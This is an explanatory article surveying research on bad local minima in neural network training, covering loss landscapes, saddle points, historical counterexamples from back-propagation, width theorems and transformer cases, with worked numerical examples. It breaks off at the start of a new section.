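# Bad local minima that score well on one metric and poorly on others

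## What makes a minimum bad

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training means changing the parameters until some score stops improving. The resulting solution can do well on that score but badly on other things people care about, such as accuracy on new examples or behaviour in conditions the training data did not cover. Researchers often call such a solution a bad local minimum. They disagree about how common these solutions are and why ordinary training so often seems to avoid them.

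The score is usually the training loss, a single number that sums up the network's errors on the training examples, so lower is better. One common choice is squared error, which is the square of the difference between the network's output and the desired output (the target), added up over all examples. Networks that choose between labels more often use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. For a fixed set of examples the loss depends only on the parameters, so people picture it as a landscape, with one dimension for each parameter and the loss as the height.

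Gradient descent is the standard way to move downhill in this landscape. The algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter (the gradient), takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. The learning rate sets the step size. Going through all the data for every step takes a lot of compute, so almost everyone uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

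A local minimum is a parameter setting that no small change improves, and a global minimum is one with the lowest loss. Where the loss is smooth, its slope is zero at both, but also at a saddle point, where some direction still leads down. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where it curves up along x and down along y. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a test that distinguishes a minimum from a saddle point using the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the amounts of curvature along its principal directions. If all of them are positive at a point with zero slope, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point.

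A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. Small image classifiers usually meet this definition, and much of the evidence about minima comes from them. Large language models meet it less clearly. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) for 257 base models. The median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had 1,040 training tokens per parameter, and the median between 10 and 100 billion had 210. These models also finish training with a loss well above zero, so applying results that assume a perfect fit to the training data requires some care.

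### Where training stops

Most of this literature uses "minimum" loosely to mean whatever low-loss point a training run ended on, which is often not a minimum in the strict sense.

Training runs can stop before the loss reaches a minimum, partly because computing budgets are limited. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best use of a fixed computing budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss finished falling. Developers now train on much more data per parameter, but they still end runs on a schedule. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model with a billion parameters whose loss on held-out text had reached 2.07 and was still falling when the schedule ended.

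Training for longer does not always help either. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tracked the size of the gradient while training a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Whenever they held the learning rate constant, the loss levelled off but the gradient stayed roughly as large as before. They extended one run from 90 epochs to 300, but saw no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient still did not shrink. A language model behaved the same way, but on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image set, the gradient could go to zero.

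Their toy example shows how a loss can settle while the weights keep moving. Gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ is guaranteed to converge if the learning rate is below 0.02, and at 0.01 it does. At 0.04, the parameters end up jumping between a few points forever. The average loss over time is still constant, so someone who plotted only that average would conclude that training had converged.

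Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, described another way that training can appear to have reached a minimum when it hasn't. A network with 819,557 parameters learned to classify handwritten digits and made no training errors by epoch 100, but its weights kept moving long distances through a flat region for as long as training continued. This differs from what Zhang and colleagues found, because the large networks they studied could not fit their data perfectly and Lipton's could. Some losses have no minimum to reach because they keep falling as the weights grow without limit. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, note that training then stops on the way to a point at infinity.

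The choice of when to stop training can decide whether a solution looks bad. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a language model with 160 million parameters through training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on one two-way choice task dropped below chance and then recovered. Stopping at the low point would have given a model with a better loss than before but a worse result on that task. Theorems about minima mostly concern exact ones, so they may or may not apply to the end point of a given training run.

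### Meanings of "bad"

"Bad" is more ambiguous than "minimum", because papers use it for at least five different failures. A solution can have one of these failures without the others.

In the older usage, a bad local minimum is one whose training loss is much worse than the best possible, so "high-loss minimum" is a clearer name. Świrszcz and colleagues, who use "bad" in this sense, built a set of ten points, five in each class, on which training a tiny network can get stuck at a loss of 0.578, with 40% of the points classified correctly. Other weights for the same network give a loss of 0.382 and classify 80% correctly. This is a failure of search, because gradient descent cannot get from the first solution to the second, even though the loss correctly ranks the second as better.

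A solution can also fit the training data but generalise poorly, meaning that it fails on new examples from the same source. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained the same image network on CIFAR-10 from two different starting points. Both runs reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the search did not fail in the sense of the last paragraph. The network got 84.8% of the test images right from an ordinary random start, and 56.0% from a start that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

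A minimum can also be bad because the model fails under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. A classifier might tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them, and so misclassify a cow on a beach. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because its backgrounds match those in the training set. Low loss and good behaviour under shift often go together, so a minimum that is bad in this way is an exception. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their language models on other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved in line with the loss on familiar text.

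Some researchers care about how a network computes its answers. Two networks can give the same answers even though one has learned a compact rule and the other something closer to a long list of special cases, and the second may be harder to understand or build on. A claim about poor internal structure needs evidence beyond the raw parameters, because different weights alone do not establish it. The d hidden units in a layer (units between the input and the output) can be reordered in d! ways without changing the function the network computes.

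Finally, a solution can fail to do what its makers wanted. The training loss is nearly always a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim, and a model can score well on the proxy without meeting the aim. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words and tested it on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, in 67 categories. In 24 of the categories, the model gave the ungrammatical sentences higher probability both early and late in training. The researchers suggest this is because the ungrammatical sentences often contain pairs of neighbouring words that are more common. "What is" is a frequent opening, for example, and "what" followed directly by a noun is rarer. Learning such frequencies helps a model predict the next word, even when they favour the ungrammatical sentence. Manna and colleagues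 note that many of the test sentences are odd in meaning, and that in some categories the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences use different verbs, so the count of 24 may overstate the model's failure. The model was also small and did worse than GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which further weakens the evidence.

Much of the dispute about bad minima comes from confusing these meanings, so it helps to specify which measure a minimum fails on. A proof that every local minimum is global in large enough networks would rule out high-loss minima, but it would not contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, because their poor solutions already fit the training set perfectly. Conversely, showing that a network can generalise badly is no evidence that gradient descent gets stuck. Dive into Deep Learning distinguishes the aim of optimisation, which is to reduce error on the training set, from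 the aim of deep learning, which is to reduce error on data in general. The two errors need not be lowest at the same point.

### Four points and a straight line

A solution can be the best possible on one measure and plainly wrong on another, as a small example worked by hand shows. The data are four points, at x = −1, −1, 1 and 100. The two at −1 have the label −1, and the other two have the label +1. The model is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx, which classifies a point by the sign of its output. Training chooses a and b to minimise the squared error. Any cut between x = −1 and x = 1 separates the classes.

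The positions average 24.75 and the labels average 0. The least-squares formula then gives a slope of 103/7552.75, so the best line is about f(x) = −0.338 + 0.0136x. The table compares it with the line most people would draw, f(x) = x.

| Point | Label | Least-squares output | Squared error | Output of f(x) = x | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 (twice) | −1 | −0.351 | 0.421 each | −1 | 0 |
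| x = 1 | +1 | −0.324 | 1.753 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 100 | +1 | 1.026 | 0.001 | 100 | 9,801 |
| Total | | | 2.60 | | 9,801 |

The least-squares line misclassifies x = 1, giving it a negative output. The line f(x) = x classifies every point correctly, but its squared error is thousands of times larger. All of that error comes from the point at x = 100, where the output is 100 and the target is 1. The output is on the correct side by a huge margin, but squared error penalises overshoots just as it does shortfalls.

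A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, so this one crosses zero at x = 24.75, far to the right of the point at 1. If the distant point were at t instead, the line would cross zero at (t − 1)/4, and the point at 1 would be misclassified once t exceeded 5. Moving a correctly labeled point further onto its own side of the boundary can therefore cause another point to be misclassified.

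No other line does better on both measures. To classify all four points correctly, a line has to be below zero at −1 and above zero at 1. The squared error of such lines approaches its lower limit, about 2.918, as they approach f(x) = 0.0105(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1. Every line that makes no mistakes therefore has a squared error above 2.91, compared with 2.60 for the line that makes one.

The fault lies in the measure, so a better search would not help. The squared error of a linear model is convex, meaning roughly that the landscape is a single bowl. *Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Grosse and Ba, states that every local minimum of a convex function is also global. Gradient descent with a suitable step size will therefore find the least-squares line from any starting point, and so will any other competent method. Other kinds of search that follow a score can go wrong in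 the same way.

### The exchange of 1988 to 1991

Researchers argued over this problem in the late 1980s, when back-propagation, an efficient way to compute gradients in a network, was becoming popular. It was mainly compared with the perceptron, an older learning rule for a single unit, which changes the weights only when the unit misclassifies an example. A convergence theorem guarantees that the perceptron rule will find weights that separate two classes if the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs puts the classes on opposite sides of a threshold. Many people assumed that gradient descent would do at least as well, as long as it did not get stuck in a local minimum.

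*Gradient descent fails to separate* (Brady, Raghavan and Slawny, 1988) disproved this presumption. It considered units that pass a weighted sum through a smooth increasing function, typically the S-shaped logistic function, and gave separable data sets for which the weights with the lowest squared error do not separate the classes. Several of these sets have no local minima for the search to get stuck in. *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (Brady, Raghavan and Slawny, 1989) gave linearly separable examples with a unique minimum that fails to separate the data, so back-propagation is certain to fail. It also gave an example with four two-dimensional vectors in which descent is likely to fail, because a large region of starting points leads to poor local minima. Networks with hidden layers can also fail to classify separable data.

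That work mixed two of the failures described above, a misleading score and a search that gets stuck. *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) isolated the stuck search. It showed that spurious minima can occur without hidden units, contrary to the common belief at the time. Its counterexample is a single unit with four weights and a threshold to learn, trained on 125 examples whose inputs consist entirely of 1s and −1s. Of the 11 distinct inputs, five appear 15 times each, five appear once each, and one appears 45 times.

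The construction works because of the S-shaped function. With a linear unit, the squared error is a sum of convex terms, one per example, so it is convex. With an S-shaped unit, a badly wrong example can sit on the flat end of the curve, where its error is large but its slope is almost zero. In this data set, the first ten inputs keep the weights near one point, where the 45 copies of the last input have nearly the largest possible error but contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The total squared error there is about 199, compared with 125 for a unit with all its weights set to zero, which outputs 0 for every input.

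Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a much smaller example with binary inputs existed. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) later constructed data that give even a single neuron a good and a bad minimum along each of d dimensions. These combine into 2^d local minima. Only the one that is good in every dimension is global, and the chance of starting in the region of a worse one approaches 1 as d grows.

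The misleading score can be fixed by not penalising outputs that lie beyond their target on the correct side. Sontag (1989), in the newsgroup post *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, gave example cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25. An output is not penalised if it is above 0.75 when the desired answer is 1, or below 0.25 when the desired answer is 0. Sontag and Sussmann (1991), in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, proved that for separable data and no hidden units, this score has no local minima that are not global, and continuous gradient descent reaches a separating set of weights in finite time from any start. This result is the gradient-descent counterpart of the perceptron's theorem.

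Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, had already proposed a one-sided squared error of this kind, and their argument explains why it works. They required that a loss never push an output away from the correct side, that it push with at least some fixed minimum force whenever an example is on the wrong side, and that it never fall below some floor. If a separating set of weights exists but gradient descent never finds one, some example is always on the wrong side. The weights therefore keep moving towards the separating set at some minimum speed, and the loss keeps falling at some minimum rate. The loss would eventually fall below its floor, which is impossible, so gradient descent must find a separating set. Ordinary squared error breaks the first condition, as the point at x = 100 shows. Squared error on an S-shaped unit can break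 the second, because the push fades on the flat end of the curve.

On the four points, the repaired loss is zero for an output of 1 or more where the label is +1, or of −1 or less where the label is −1. The line f(x) = x gives −1, −1, 1 and 100, so its loss drops from 9,801 to zero, and it makes no mistakes. The old least-squares line's loss is almost unchanged at about 2.59, so the line with the lower loss is now also the one with fewer mistakes. Cross-entropy would also have worked, since Wittner and Denker note that an entropy loss meets their conditions. On these points, it falls towards zero as the slope of f(x) = bx grows but never reaches it, so this is one of the cases where there is no finite minimum and training stops while the slope is still growing.

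The guarantee depends on the data being separable. The set of 125 examples is not separable, because five of its inputs are mirror images of five others and have the same target. Sontag and Sussmann showed that with S-shaped units and data that no weights can separate, bad local minima may occur even under the repaired score. Wittner and Denker recommended a loss of this kind for networks with hidden layers too, but thought a similar guarantee was probably impossible to prove for them, because units on the flat end of their curve can leave the layers below with almost no error signal.

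## The view that large networks have no bad minima

Concern about local minima once helped turn researchers from neural networks to methods with convex losses. People who kept training larger networks with SGD noticed that runs from different random starts ended with very similar results. Many came to believe that large networks have no bad minima in the older sense of minima with high loss. Some theorems rule these out completely, but only for restricted kinds of network. Arguments about more realistic networks are less rigorous and support only the claim that training is very unlikely to end at a high-loss minimum.

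### Saddle points in many dimensions

No direction can lead down from a local minimum, which is a hard condition to meet when there are millions of directions. Suppose each eigenvalue of the Hessian at a zero-slope point were independently positive or negative with equal chance. With N parameters, all of them would be positive with probability 1/2^N, which is one in four for two parameters, about one in a thousand for ten, and effectively zero for a million. Almost every zero-slope point in a large network would then be a saddle point.

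*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) makes a more careful argument, which allows for the fact that eigenvalues are not independent coin flips. It uses results from statistical physics about random smooth surfaces in many dimensions. At a zero-slope point of such a surface, the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution whose position depends on the height of the point. When the semicircle is centred on zero, half the eigenvalues are negative. It moves to the right as the height falls, and at the global minimum all the eigenvalues are positive. Higher zero-slope points therefore have more directions leading down, and exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows. On such a surface, nearly all local minima are almost as low as the global one.

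Dauphin and colleagues checked whether the same pattern holds for a network's loss, which is not a random surface. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then found zero-slope points and counted the negative eigenvalues at each. The points fell along a rising curve, as predicted, although the eigenvalues did not form a semicircle. This is decent support for the argument, but it covers only small networks and the points the search happened to reach.

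Many of the eigenvalues were close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat around these points. Gradient descent moves away from a saddle along each downward direction at a speed proportional to the curvature, so it can take a very long time to leave when the curvature is small. A run stuck on such a plateau looks much like a run stuck at a minimum. Newton's method avoids the slowness by dividing each step by the curvature, but where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step and sends the method towards the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddles are the main obstacle to training large networks, and proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead.

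### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive this picture from the structure of a network. Their networks used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the input value multiplied by every weight along the way, provided that all the units on the path are active. The loss then resembles the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. To make the two match exactly, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

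- the input values on different paths are independent draws from a normal distribution, although in a real network one input feeds many paths;
- every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input;
- a much smaller set of distinct weights would give nearly the same predictions, and these weights appear about equally often in every combination;
- the average squared weight is fixed.

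Mathematicians had already worked out where the zero-slope points of this spin glass lie. When the model is large, all those with only a few downward directions lie in a band just above the global minimum. The lowest level of the band contains only local minima. Saddles with one downward direction appear at the next level, then saddles with two, and so on. For a network with H layers of weights, the top of the band is at −2Λ√((H−1)/H), where Λ grows with the size of the network. Almost all zero-slope points above the band are saddles with many downward directions, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially with network size.

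Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends up in this band, and that the minima it finds there also have good test error. They saw no point in searching for the global minimum, because the search would take exponentially long and the result would often overfit the training set. To test this, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on 10-by-10-pixel images of digits. After rescaling, the test losses clustered more tightly as the networks grew, while small networks more often ended in noticeably worse solutions.

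The experiment fits the conjecture, but the derivation is weak. Choromanska and colleagues said their assumptions might be unrealistic. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the target labels drop out of the simplified loss, so its value is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Some tasks are much harder to learn than others, and a model without labels can't represent that difference.

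### Networks where the result is a theorem

Kawaguchi proved a stronger claim about a simpler kind of network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. It can only compute linear functions of its input, but its loss is not convex in the weights, because the weights multiply each other. Kawaguchi showed that with squared error, every local minimum of such a network is global and every other point with zero slope is a saddle. The theorem holds for any depth and layer widths, under mild conditions on the data, such as at least as many input dimensions as output dimensions and no exact redundancy among the inputs.

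The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit, one output and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. If the two weights are w and v, the output is vw and the loss is (1 − vw)². Its slopes are −2w(1 − vw) in the v direction and −2v(1 − vw) in the w direction. Both are zero in two cases:

- When vw = 1, the loss is zero. These points form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and all of them are global minima.
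- When v = w = 0, the loss is 1. The second derivatives in v and w alone are zero here and the mixed one is −2, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are +2 and −2.

The origin is therefore a saddle. Moving away from it, the loss rises along the line v = −w, where it is (1 + v²)², and falls along v = w, where it is (1 − v²)² and reaches zero at v = 1 and v = −1. The loss has only this saddle, and no bad minimum, between its two separate sets of good minima.

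Adding a third layer gives the loss (1 − uvw)². The origin is still a saddle, but all the second derivatives there are now zero, so the Hessian no longer identifies a direction that lowers the loss. Moving all three weights from the origin to 0.01 lowers the loss by only about 0.000002, compared with about 0.0002 when both weights of the two-layer network move to 0.01. Kawaguchi calls saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue "bad" and showed that they exist in every linear network with two or more hidden layers. Standard guarantees that gradient methods escape saddles quickly do not apply to these saddles.

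Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each path switches on at random, independently of the input and the weights. Averaging over that randomness turns the network back into a linear one, so we can conclude little from the extension about ordinary ReLU networks.

A more recent theorem covers networks that compute non-linear functions. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs step by step up a tree. Each step is linear in each input separately, as the product xy is in x and y, but the whole function can be non-linear. These networks can compute any logical formula that uses each variable once. Furman and colleagues proved that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum that also has minimum norm (roughly, no wastefully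 large weights) is a global minimum. Even without the norm condition, a path that never goes uphill leads from any non-optimal point to a lower loss. They verified the two main theorems with the Lean proof assistant.

Yet gradient descent cannot efficiently learn everything these networks can represent. The standard hard case is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s among some unknown subset of the inputs is odd. The number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of inputs. Furman and colleagues found a possible cause in saddles like the one at the origin of (1 − uvw)². For parity on n inputs, a half-learned solution sits at a saddle so flat that no direction of descent appears in at least the first n/2 − 1 orders of derivatives. Ruling out high-loss minima therefore doesn't show that training will succeed in a reasonable time.

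### Counterexamples in non-linear networks

Ordinary networks apply a non-linear activation function, such as a ReLU, between layers, and this easily creates high-loss minima. For example, the loss (1 − ReLU(w))², which has a single weight, is zero at w = 1. But for every negative w, the unit outputs zero, the loss is 1 and the slope is zero. A unit in this state is called dead. Świrszcz and colleagues proved that any ReLU network for predicting numbers has minima of this sort. Because the training set is finite, low enough biases (the constants added to each unit's input) can make every unit in a layer output zero for every example.

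Bad local minima can also occur without dead units. Another of their examples has a single ReLU unit and five points (x, y) at (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The function ReLU(x − 3) fits the first three perfectly and outputs zero for the others, for a squared error of 9 + 9 = 18. The function ReLU(−7x − 4) fits the point at x = −1 perfectly and outputs zero for the rest, for an error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. The first solution is a local minimum. To reach the second, the unit's input weight would have to change from positive to negative, and every small step in that direction worsens the fit to the right-hand points.

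Two later papers, both using squared error, made it harder to dismiss these examples as odd data sets and tiny networks. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that for almost any real data set, a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinitely many local minima that do no better than the best linear fit. The result still holds if the activation function is nearly linear, with slope 1 on one side of zero and 1.001 on the other.

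*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) showed that making a network wider doesn't remove the problem either. Ding and colleagues had set out to prove the opposite. A well-known older theorem held that a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped units has no high-loss minima if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples. They proved similar statements for one and two training examples, but their proof failed at three, and they found a counterexample that also refutes the older theorem.

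The network's predictions on all N examples can be pictured as one point in N-dimensional space and the targets as another. A small change to the weights moves the prediction point. Ding and colleagues chose weights for which the possible moves lie, to a close approximation, along a few directions fixed by the inputs. They then chose targets so that none of these moves brings the two points closer together. The table lists each theorem's assumptions.

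| Theorem | Network | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | One hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units, one output | Distinct inputs, and targets that no linear model fits perfectly |
| Ding and colleagues, smooth activations | Any depth and width, with at least two units in the last hidden layer | Almost any inputs, with more than about d²/2 examples for d input dimensions; specially chosen targets |
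| Ding and colleagues, S-shaped units | One hidden layer, at least as wide as the number of examples | One-dimensional inputs, more than five examples; a range of targets, not just isolated ones |
| Ding and colleagues, partly linear activations | Every hidden layer wider than the input | Almost any inputs and targets, with more examples than input dimensions plus one |

The theorem in the second row is less general than it looks. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values each, it would need about 4.7 million training images, but the data set has 50,000. It also relies on targets chosen to create bad minima. The last row is more relevant to practice because it includes ReLU networks and does not depend on special targets.

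These theorems refute the claim that large non-linear networks have no high-loss minima. They are consistent with the saddle-point argument, which is about typical zero-slope points, because a few exceptions could exist in every network and still be far too rare for training to reach.

A weaker version of that claim is true. Li, Ding and Sun (2020) proved in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, no high-loss minimum is surrounded on all sides by higher loss. Any remaining high-loss minima are more like plateaus, where after an arbitrarily small change to the weights, a path exists along which the loss falls to the global minimum.

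Suppose the last hidden layer's responses to the N examples are linearly independent, meaning that no example's responses are a weighted sum of the others'. Then some choice of output weights fits any given set of N targets exactly. Squared error is convex in the output weights, so adjusting them alone can bring the loss to zero without ever raising it. If the responses are not independent, a tiny change to the earlier layers will usually make them so.

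Li and colleagues also showed that width matters by finding data for which a network with one unit fewer than the number of examples has a fully enclosed high-loss minimum. Few practical networks have a last hidden layer wide enough for the theorem, but under further conditions it also holds when the wide layer comes earlier. That is closer to practice, since the widest layer of the image network VGG has about 3 million units, compared with 1.2 million training images in the ImageNet competition. However, gradient descent may not find a path down even when one exists.

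### A minimum inherited from a linear model

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda*, turned the existence argument into a method for constructing bad local minima and tried it on real networks. The method relies on the fact that a ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so a network whose units are all active on every training example behaves exactly like a linear model on those examples.

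The four points on which a straight line failed, at x = −1 (twice), 1 and 100, are an example. The best line was about −0.338 + 0.0136x, with a squared error of 2.60. A ReLU network with two hidden units can reproduce this line at these points. The first unit computes ReLU(0.0136x + 1), and the network's output is that value minus 1.338. The added 1 keeps the unit's input positive at all four points, and the output layer subtracts it. The second unit outputs a constant 1 and has no connection to the output.

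If every weight changes slightly, both units stay active at all four points, so the network still computes a straight line on the data. It already computes the line with the lowest squared error, so it is at a local minimum, with a loss of 2.60. The same network could reach a loss of zero by computing −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), which matches all four labels.

Goldblum and colleagues' general construction works for a ReLU network of any depth:

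1. Find a local minimum of a linear model on the training data. If some layer of the network is narrower than the input and output, restrict the linear model to what can pass through that layer.
2. Split the linear model's matrix into two factors, and put one in the first layer and the other in the last.
3. Add a bias to the first layer that is large enough to make every unit's input positive on every training example.
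4. Let the middle layers pass the values on unchanged.
5. Subtract the effect of the added bias in the last layer.

Small changes to the weights leave all the units active, so the linear model's minimum is also a local minimum of the whole network. The construction is consistent with Kawaguchi's theorem because the best linear solution is a global minimum for a deep linear network. With ReLUs, the network can usually do better, so that solution is usually only a local minimum.

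To test whether training would get stuck, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which got 40.5% of the test images right. They then started a multilayer network from weights corresponding to this classifier. They also tried ordinary random starts and starts with unusually large biases. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.303.

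| Start | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random start | 4.596 | 0.006 |
| Built from the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Large biases (+20) | 31.204 | 2.330 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.445 | 2.315 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.209 | 0.220 |

The network built from the linear classifier made almost no progress, and its units were still active on the whole training set at the end. Its gradient had not quite reached zero, so it ended near a minimum but perhaps not exactly at one. The networks with the largest biases did no better than chance. Smaller biases caused a milder problem, and only when Goldblum and colleagues trained without momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into the next. ResNet-18, a deeper image network, ended at a loss of 0.00014 from an ordinary start and about 2.30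 when started with large biases.

The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 113,599 at the solution built from the linear classifier and about 24 at the ordinary one. The bad solution's maximum curvature was thus thousands of times greater, and some researchers treat such sharpness as a warning sign.

One objection is that nobody starts training with biases of 20. Goldblum and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that networks avoid high-loss minima because people have refined starting weights and training methods over the years. That seems right. If so, training succeeds partly because of where it starts, and a description of the landscape alone can't explain its success.

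### How often ordinary starts get stuck

Small networks often fail to fit their training data from ordinary starting weights. Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on four points, a flattened version of the XOR problem, in which opposite corners of a square share a label. With ReLU units and plain gradient descent, 16% of runs with two hidden units classified all the points correctly, compared with 86% of runs with seven. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter, did worse, at 7% with two units and 69% with seven.

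Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) give the most detailed counts in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. They trained a "student" network to copy a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind, which had 17 ReLU units, using 10,000 random starts for each student size. The student reached the global minimum in 13% of runs when it also had 17 units, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19.

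Huang and colleagues could also explain the failures. In a bad minimum, one or more student units point in roughly the opposite direction to the teacher's units, and the rest compensate until the gradient is zero. An extra unit makes the minima with a single reversed unit unstable. Minima with two or more reversed units can survive, but fewer runs end in them.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. In a separate comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent with 19 units succeeded in only 77.5% of runs, while training both layers succeeded in 99.5%. The inputs were drawn from a normal distribution, and the loss was an average over all possible inputs, so there was no finite training set to fit. "Overparameterised" here means having more units than the teacher, which differs from the usual sense.

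Training from an ordinary starting point can also lead to places that only look like minima. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks on several problems and found that they often ended up in long, nearly flat channels. Along a channel, two units become more alike while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling extremely slowly. The losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending up in a channel isn't much of a failure. In tiny networks without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs stopped on plateaus where two units were exact duplicates, and the network did only as well as a smaller one. Such plateaus were almost absent in networks with biases.

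Most of this evidence is about small, simple networks, but high-loss minima also exist in simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Attention with Markov* (2024) studies simple sequences of 0s and 1s in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A 0 changes to a 1 with probability p, and a 1 to a 0 with probability q. The paper proves that if p + q is more than 1, a one-layer transformer that uses the same weights to read and to predict symbols has a bad local minimum, where it ignores the current symbol and gives each symbol a probability equal to its overall frequency. If p and q are both 0.9, for example, the loss at this minimum is 0.693, compared with 0.325 for the best solution.

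Whether training ends in a bad minimum depends on the starting weights. In *Local to Global*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) reduced the same transformer to two parameters, based on a pattern they saw in trained models, and worked out where training leads from every starting point. Bad minima exist on both sides of p + q = 1. When p + q is above 1, the usual small random weights lie close to these minima and training converges to them, but when p + q is below 1, the same weights lead to the global minimum. A standard starting point can therefore fail systematically on one task and succeed on a very similar one. Makkuva and colleagues also recommended other starting weights, which worked better in their experiments.

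Other results on transformers are mixed. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a transformer that learns to classify new points from labelled examples in its input. The training loss is not convex but has only one local minimum, and training approaches it exponentially fast. By contrast, *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) shows that varying even one parameter of a simplified transformer can produce separate valleys in the loss. The paper's guarantee that SGD converges applies only to runs that start in the right valley.

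Transformer training can also slow down without reaching a minimum. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied transformers trained to predict each token from a fixed number of previous ones. They found that the loss has almost zero slope at solutions that use too few of those tokens. This would explain why the loss sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly, and it fits Dauphin and colleagues' emphasis on plateaus.

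The evidence supports a limited version of the view. High-loss minima exist in most non-linear networks, but in the small networks where researchers have counted them, a little extra width and sensible initialization are usually enough to avoid them. The transformer results make it hard to extend this finding to every task, though they come from models far simpler than those in use.

### Low training loss and other measures

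Even if every local minimum were global, this would only guarantee a low training loss. Choromanska and colleagues' conjecture also covers test error, but the spin-glass theorem they rely on is only about the height of the loss surface. In their experiment, the correlation between training loss and test loss was 0.76 among networks with 25 hidden units and 0.41 among networks with 500. Part of this drop may be because the training losses of large networks are so similar, but the more similar they are, the less useful they are for predicting which network will do better on new data.

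On the four training points, the network −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has zero loss, and it outputs 1 everywhere from x = 1 to x = 100. Three more units can subtract ReLU(x − 40) − 2ReLU(x − 50) + ReLU(x − 60), which is zero at every training point but rises to 10 at x = 50. The new network still has zero loss, so it is also a global minimum, but if the true boundary is somewhere between −1 and 1, it misclassifies everything between 41 and 59.

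## The view that bad minima abound but ordinary training avoids them

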